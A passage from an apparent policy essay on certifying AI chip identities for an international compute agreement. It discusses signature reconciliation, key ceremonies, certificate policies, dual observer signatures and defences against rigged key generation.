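If the observers count 42,000 packaged chips in one production run, including those that later fail, and the module's counter rises by 42,350, then 350 signatures remain unexplained.

A retry happens when the station loses its connection just after the module has signed, and requests the signature again. The two certificates have the same serial number and public key, so the second gives nobody a new ability. Rework happens when a chip fails to store its key properly and goes through the station again. Its two certificates have the same serial number but different public keys, and the station's log should show two visits. Rework needs more care because the older certificate is still valid and someone might hold its secret key. Any other surplus signature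 may have certified an extra device key.

Let $P$ be the number of packaged chips, $S$ the number of signatures, $t$ the retries, $w$ the repeat signatures from rework and $E$ the extra keys. Let $U$ be the number of packaged chips that never got a certificate. Then

$$S = (P - U) + t + w + E,$$

and so

$$E = (S - P) + U - t - w.$$

If the logs record 210 retries and 110 cases of rework, and every packaged chip got a certificate, then $E = 350 - 320 = 30$. But if 400 chips failed before the module signed anything for them, 430 signatures are unexplained. With 500 early failures, 500 extra keys and no retries or rework, the counter would read exactly 42,000, so the totals would balance despite the extra keys.

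The observers therefore have to match individual items as well as totals. They should be able to trace each certificate to a serial number, and each serial number to a chip that was either boxed for shipping or scrapped. This is tedious but exact, unlike estimating output from a foundry's yield. Fewer surplus signatures would make the work easier, since the same rate over 4 million chips would leave about 33,000 to trace.

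Even before anyone has explained the last 30, the verifier can take the list of public keys that the observers matched to chips and refuse every other key, whatever certificate comes with it. The counter is still useful because a surplus shows that someone may have misused the module, and because other verifiers may be checking only the certificate chain.

### Who controls the signing keys

A counter records only the signatures made in its own module. If the provisioning authority's key was created outside that module, or if another module holds a backup, the chipmaker can use the key elsewhere, and the counter won't record those signatures. Observers therefore have to be present when the key is created and know about every copy.

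#### The internet's root key

Outsiders already watch how the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) handles the root signing key for DNSSEC. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. The chain of signatures ends at the root key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff to create root keys only at ceremonies planned in advance. Three of seven "Crypto Officers" must take part to activate a module that contains a current key. These officers come from separate organisations not affiliated with ICANN or its subsidiary PTI, which run IANA's functions, or with Verisign, which maintains the root zone.

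IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says that each officer brings a safe deposit box key, which gives access to the credentials for signing. The officers also observe the proceedings and report on them to the wider internet community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) has separate roles for internal, external and staff witnesses. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of the ceremonies, along with independent audit reports. IANA scheduled the 62nd ceremony for 12 August 2026, to sign the keys for the fourth quarter and destroy two signing modules, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

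A chipmaker could create its root, intermediate and provisioning keys in much the same way. These keys are rarely created, and a few outsiders can attend each time. Certifying each device this way would be impractical, since 42,000 signatures at one minute each would take 700 hours. The officers could instead unlock the module for a fixed number of signatures per production run.

Two rival states would also have to change the three-of-seven rule to require at least one officer from each side. The current rule suits officers who have no common employer, but if three of the seven answered to the US government, they could activate the module without anyone from China.

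A key ceremony can show that the right people used a key for the planned purpose, but not that a public key on the list belongs to a chip. This problem doesn't arise with the internet's root key.

#### Certificate policies and quorums

A certificate policy sets out how an issuer creates and manages certificates, so that others can judge how far to rely on them. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* does this for American classified networks. Every certificate below the root contains a number that identifies the policy it falls under. The parties to an AI agreement could reserve such a number for chips provisioned under observation. But a dishonest authority could put that number in any certificate, so it would be safer to give observed production its own signing keys. The National Security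 Agency runs the root authority in the classified system, which American agencies can accept, but China couldn't accept that arrangement in an AI agreement.

Some policies require several people to approve each use of a signing key. Tange (2026) audited the certificates that Fortanix, a Californian company, issues for key attestation and provisioning. According to the audit, every operation with the certificate authority's keys needs approval from a quorum, and a hardware security module enforces this. A quorum protects a company against a single dishonest employee. It does much less against the company's managers, or a government that pressures them, if the company appoints all the members. Fortanix also supplied the policies that Tange used for the audit. In an agreement between states, both sides would have to appoint members of the quorum and write the policy together.

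#### Britain's smart meters

Smart meters are a closer comparison, because an authority has to certify them in very large numbers. The Smart Energy Code Company's *Device Certificate Policy*, part of the industry code that governs Britain's smart-metering system, requires that no single person be able to create one of the authority's signing keys. The authority may not create private keys for the devices or offer to store copies of them. Once an applicant accepts a device certificate, the authority places it in a repository. The authority must not knowingly certify the same public key twice, and this rule would also remove most retries from the reconciliation.

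The most useful rule for AI chips limits the life of each issuing key. The authority must stop using the key after three months or 100,000 device certificates, whichever comes first, and then verifiably destroy it. The key's own certificate stays valid, so meters that already have certificates still pass verification.

If a chipmaker had destroyed its 2024 provisioning keys in 2024, no government could make it sign more certificates with them in 2027. The limit on how many certificates each key may sign should be close to the size of the production run. A key that may sign 100,000 certificates but serves only 42,000 chips could sign 58,000 extra ones. Four million chips would need at least 40 keys even at the British limit of 100,000 certificates per key.

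The code also requires a separate policy authority to approve the certification authority's written procedures, and the certification authority must warn the policy authority when a key is near its limit. Only people in a dedicated audit role may read the audit log, and the archived log must be kept for at least seven years. A chipmaker that followed rules like these couldn't quietly relax its own procedures.

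Other parts of the British system would be a poor model. The policy's section on authenticating devices consists of the words "Not used". The authority checks the organisations and people who request certificates, and relies on them to verify the device details they submit. Checking the applicants wouldn't by itself stop an approved company from getting a certificate for a meter that doesn't exist.

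The authority also never revokes a certificate, even if someone steals an issuing key. In that case, it stops using the key, destroys its own copies and informs the affected companies. For AI chips, a verifier would need another way to reject certificates issued by the thief, such as the observers' list. The Smart Energy Code Company requires the authority's systems to be in the United Kingdom. That rule gives Britain control over its own infrastructure, but between rivals it would put the signing module within reach of one side.

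#### NVIDIA's policies

The index page of NVIDIA's device identity site has an entry for certificate policies, but the text of those policies is hard to find by public search, and the entry alone doesn't commit the company to anything. The technical documentation for the switch trays describes where NVIDIA stores device keys and which authorities certify them, but NVIDIA can change these arrangements with the next version.

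Before relying on NVIDIA's certificates, a government should ask for the company's key provisioning policies and look for specific promises about who must be present when someone uses a provisioning key, how long the key lasts, whether the module holding it counts its signatures, what happens to the certificates of rejected chips, and which outside auditor checks all this.

### A second signature

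The observers' list of matched keys becomes a second line of defence if they sign it. For a chip with identity $id$ and public key $pk$, the verifier then requires both

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{C},\; id \,\|\, pk,\; \sigma_C) = \text{accept}$$

and

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{O},\; id \,\|\, pk,\; \sigma_O) = \text{accept},$$

where $C$ is the chipmaker's provisioning authority and $O$ the observers. The chipmaker can still sign certificates for a thousand invented chips, but the verifier rejects them unless the observers sign too. What the chipmaker could do alone now takes collusion.

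If each of the two signing keys has a 1% chance of being misused in a year, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are misused in the same year is 0.01%. The chances aren't independent if one government can pressure both signers, so the observers' key should work only with approval from both the American and Chinese sides. A Chinese official would then have to consent to an extra device key for an American data centre, or to a key for a nonexistent H100 meant to incriminate China.

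The observers must sign only what they have seen. If they sign whatever file the chipmaker sends, the chipmaker could get a false one signed without an accomplice, because an official too busy to check it would be enough.

Chips can hold a second certificate if their makers allow it. In the Open Compute Project's draft, one device can have several certificate owners at once, each with its own root key, and whoever requests an attestation can choose between them. Where a product doesn't allow this, as with the external roots of trust in NVIDIA's switch trays, a stored file would be enough, since certificates can reach verifiers in other ways, according to the draft. Fingerprints of the certificates for 4 million chips take up 128 megabytes, at 32 bytes each.

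Observers could also refuse to sign. A Chinese official who objected to every batch could keep new American chips out of the agreement's count, so the agreement would need a deadline for objections and someone to settle them. The chips would work without the second signature, so it wouldn't stop a prover from running undeclared chips. It also wouldn't help against copied keys, because a copied key belongs to a genuine chip and both signers vouched for it in good faith.

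### Old chips, other factories and rigged designs

Oversight that starts in 2027 comes too late for the H100s already in data centres. No outsider watched their keys being created or counted the signatures. If an old provisioning key still exists, whoever holds it could also sign a certificate today and backdate it to 2023.

The verifier can limit the damage by setting a date after which it accepts a certificate from an unobserved authority only if the key is already on its list. The chipmaker then can't keep adding identities, but extra device keys listed before that date will stay there unless inspectors look for the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Ordinary growth would also reduce the share of computing capacity that comes from unobserved chips. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, and all the new chips came from observed lines,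 unobserved chips would provide at most an eighth of that capacity after three years.

Coverage is also a problem, because NVIDIA lists four provisioning authorities for even one type of switch tray. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Keeping one observer from each side at each of 20 signing modules would therefore take 168 people, and watching test stations and counting scrap would take more. The chipmaker could reduce this number by signing in fewer places. The observers would also need permission from every government that hosts a factory.

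If the verifier accepts only certificates from observed authorities, a factory that oversight missed can't issue extra device keys that pass verification. But it can still make working chips, with or without certificates, and a prover can run them at an undeclared site. To guard against hidden chips, oversight has to cover every production line for these chips, starting before the dies are cut from the wafer.

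Even if observers recorded all 42,000 chips creating their keys, a chipmaker that had planted a predictable random-number generator would still know every key. Comparing a scanned chip with its design files might expose such a generator, but Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

Observers could protect against a predictable generator by adding a random number of their own, in a way that lets them check that the chip used it. The method would need chips built for it, and relies on the elliptic-curve relation $X = xG$ between a secret key $x$ and its public key $X$:

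1. The chip creates $x$ and sends out $X$.
2. The observers' own equipment, connected directly to the chip, sends it a random number $e$, to which both governments have contributed.
3. The chip uses $d = x + e$ as its device key and sends out the public key $D$.
4. The observers check that $D = X + eG$.

A chip that ignored $e$, or used only part of it, would fail step 4. Even if the chipmaker could predict $x$, it wouldn't know $d$ without $e$, and the observers would need $x$ to know $d$. But the chip still has to sign attestations with $d$. If the chipmaker has rigged the signing circuit to use values of $k$ that the chipmaker can predict, it can calculate $d$ from the first signature it sees.
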